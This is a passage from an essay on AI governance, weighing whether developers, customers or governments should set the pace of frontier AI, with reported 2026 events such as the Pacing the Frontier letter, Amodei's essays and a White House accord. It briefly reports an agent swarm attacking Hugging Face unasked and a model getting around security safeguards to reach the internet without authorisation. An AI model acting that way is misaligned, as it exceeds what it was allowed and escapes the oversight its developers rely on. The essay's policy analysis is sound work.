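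A company also keeps much of the profit from a launch, while everyone shares the danger. Courts can correct this for ordinary harm by making the company pay, but no company can pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $500 billion, but the company expects to pay only $10 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but thinks it is not enough on its own, and Amodei agrees.

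By the same reasoning, a company can also move too slowly. Patients often value a cure at far more than its price, so the company that sells it receives only part of the benefit. A developer may therefore neglect a medicine that would save many poor people while rushing out a general system that endangers everyone.

### Trusting a developer's own judgement

Developers have advantages as judges of the public good. Their staff know the models better than any official, and they can stop a training run the same day. Anthropic, quoted in Lawfare, describes its strategy as "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier.

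Amodei hopes that a careful company can also improve its rivals, through what he calls a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practices.

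William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, distrusts this kind of reasoning altogether. He points out that people had plausible arguments for joining the Manhattan Project and for using its bombs on Japan. He would rather developers follow principles that limit the harm if their view of the world is wrong or their thinking is corrupt.

Arithmetic supports him. Suppose five developers are each considering a launch that would be a mistake, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any of them can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is 67%. Mistaken caution is far less likely to prevail. If the launch would in fact be safe and each has a 20% chance of wrongly holding back, all five will hold back only 0.03% of the time. (Real developers read the same research, so their errors would be less independent than this, but the difference would remain.)

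A company's intentions may also change. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further, and it expects to revise its principles as it learns more. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the safety wording from its mission statement as its nonprofit ceded almost three quarters of its control to investors and employees. This does not prove that OpenAI's conduct changed, but it shows that outsiders could not rely much on the old wording.

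### Following users' demand

A developer might let its customers decide how urgent the next model is. A hospital that pays for a better model has given up something to get it, which most poll respondents have not done. Demand also reflects local knowledge, since the hospital knows which of its problems the model would solve.

But customers have no reason to count the danger to other people. Suppose a new model would be worth £240 a year to each of 100 million users, and releasing it would give everyone on Earth an extra one in 100,000 chance of dying. If each person would want £20 to accept that risk, the users gain £24 billion in the first year, while the world's eight billion people bear a risk they would want £160 billion to accept. Each user still gains £220 after subtracting the £20 for their own risk, so demand will be strong.

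Demand also gives the most weight to the people with the most money. A dying woman in a poor country may need AI-designed medicine more urgently than any subscriber, yet add nothing to a developer's revenue. A customer who buys the newest model because competitors have it may still vote for a law that slows everyone down, much as Marglin's citizens would save more if everybody had to. Sales are therefore useful evidence of which applications people want first, but they don't reliably show how much shared danger people would accept.

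### From the July letter to the December replies

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models and for the government to block dangerous ones. The following month, employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories in July, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), and later reached 1,386. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They wanted "the option to buy time", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

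Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

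Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that these could be verified.

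VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Musk backed the direction. In Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman endorses independent auditors and shared standards but insists that pacing does not mean stopping. The analyst Michael Parekh (2026) adds in *AI* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and that Washington called the plan a hoax.

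Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI then delayed training its own most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

On 29 September, President Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed a one-page accord. They promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026,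 *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic's Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

The second essay, on 30 November, set out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release or a training run.
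- Independent evaluators work inside every frontier company.
- Companies wait, for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.
- The government blocks models that cross a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic also took some steps on its own. Parekh says Amodei presents them as experiments. The company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. It postponed training its next model from November to at least January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved.

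The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) treats the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommended as a sign of investor pressure. The company had gone public that month, and its shares had fallen below their initial price the week before. They rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but investors did not obviously punish the company for this modest caution.

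The same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Two models with the same perplexity could differ in how well they hack computers, so a regulator would need other tests. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would inspect developers, or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules.

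By 2 December, eleven weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen could cite no new laws and no real enforcement. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

### What the delays would buy, and for whom

Lifland estimates how long companies would delay two milestones by applying the waiting periods to every new model. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

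| Waiting period | Delay before AI automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Häggström expects Anthropic's six-week training delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because research continues in the meantime. He compares Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models remain before the danger becomes extreme. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

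The proposals also differ in whose impatience they accommodate and in how far they let the public decide.

| Proposal | Whose time preferences it serves | Say for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter | People who want to keep the choice open, since it sets no pace | Indirect, through the US government |
| Amodei's three steps | People who would wait a year or two for safety | Indirect, through the governments he asks to take part |
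| White House accord | People who want speed, including investors | Almost none, because compliance is voluntary |
| Amodei's five principles | People who would accept delays of months | Through Congress, if it passes a law |
| Anthropic's own delays | People who would accept delays of weeks | None |
| OpenAI's limits | Unclear until someone sets the first limit | Altman and Brockman want society to decide how far AI should exceed people |

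Even the slowest of these timetables is much faster than the pause until safety is proven that most Americans supported in one survey.

### The case against the pacing plans

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argues that audits have fixed costs that large companies "can absorb" and small ones cannot. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion, but all the revenue of one that earned $20 million.

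Amodei's rules would exempt the smaller company only until it neared the frontier, which is when it would begin to threaten the leading companies. Sacks's objection therefore has some force against audits, but less against the waiting period, which most burdens whoever has the strongest model. The exemption is also risky because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

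President Trump has a different objection. Basu reports that he treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and has vowed not to "stifle" the technology. The usual argument for putting dominance first is that if America slows down, China will take the lead and set the terms for everyone else. Amodei accepts much of this, since he too wants to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, but he thinks America can slow down moderately without losing its lead if it also restricts exports of advanced chips.

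According to Parekh, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. On Lifland's figures, the longer waiting period would delay the second milestone by 3.5 to 5 months, which could erase from about 30% to over 80% of that lead. That would be a serious loss to someone who thinks Chinese leadership would be disastrous, but the lead would shrink this much only if China kept going at full speed. The Trump administration has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so it does not regard all cooperation as hopeless.

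In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but would not let the competing companies write the rules. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that it did not lead Amodei to delay Anthropic's flotation. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineers alongside them earn will eventually apply for a job at the company.

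Amodei's September plan asked governments to require embedded evaluators, but no such law exists yet. A law that left the companies to pay the evaluators would not address Karpf's point about salaries. A public body could hire the evaluators, pay them competitively from a levy on AI companies, and bar them from joining those companies for some years.

### Three kinds of pause

A leading company can use its lead to make its launch safer. Suppose it is four months ahead of its only rival, and the first launch determines the danger. The leader's launch would carry a 10% risk today, falling by one percentage point a month. The rival is less careful and would launch at a 15% risk as soon as it caught up. The leader does best to wait four months, until its own risk is 6%, because if it waited longer the rival would launch first.

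But the leader cannot be sure how far behind the rival is. If there is a 25% chance that its lead is only three months, waiting three months carries a 7% risk and waiting four carries 8.25% on average, so uncertainty shortens the pause. Parekh reports that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this method cannot provide the years that Lifland thinks safety research needs.

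A national moratorium would stop American companies from overtaking one another, so they could wait together for as long as the country's lead over China lasts. A moratorium on large training runs alone might achieve very little, judging by Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

A moratorium can also lead to a sudden jump when it ends. If computing power kept doubling every six months, as in Gan's scenario, developers could begin training with four times as much computing power after a year's ban. They would skip the intermediate models in which problems might have appeared on a smaller scale. Lifting the ban in stages would reduce this danger, but a government worried about China would be tempted to lift it all at once.

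Only an international agreement could safely allow a delay of many years. Lifland wants the American pause to come before the talks, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Under this plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei would keep restricting chip exports while seeking cooperation. The restrictions protect the American lead, but they may make China suspect that the slowdown is meant to preserve that lead.

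Countries could also cheat. With computing power doubling every six months, a secret project with an eighth of the leader's computing power would reach the leader's current level in 18 months. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller projects unless the agreement also limited chip production. If inspection worked perfectly, the body in charge could postpone a launch indefinitely, as Bostrom fears.

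A longer pause needs more public consent. A six-month delay does little harm even to an impatient person, but about 8% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. A company may reasonably make its customers wait six months, but it has no authority to impose a ten-year delay on the world.

### Who should decide what

These arguments support letting developers move more slowly than the law allows, but not faster. One company's excessive caution rarely stops everyone, and a delay of months does most people little harm, but one company's mistake could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Developers should also choose their own safety methods, provided that they show inspectors the results.

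This freedom to delay needs an exception for medicine. If only one company has a proven cure, its caution delays treatment for everybody. A state could require the company to supply the drug without making it release the AI system that designed the drug.

States should decide how much risk is acceptable, since that is a judgement about everybody's lives. They also need the power to block a launch and to let companies coordinate a slowdown without breaking competition law. Lotz reports that Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that American states can exceed, which would let the public seek stricter limits from their state government if Washington set weak ones. Governments would have to decide together on any delay longer than a country's lead over others.

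The best objection is that states race too. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. A government that counted only American lives would treat a catastrophe that killed everyone as one twenty-fifth of its real size, but would count the national advantage of leading in full. It would have the same reasons to hurry as a company, and it would also have an army and the power to keep its programmes secret. The law could bar governments from ordering a developer to speed up, but it could not make a reluctant government set a limit. Without a limit, the public would depend on developers' restraint, which competition makes hard to sustain for more than a few months.
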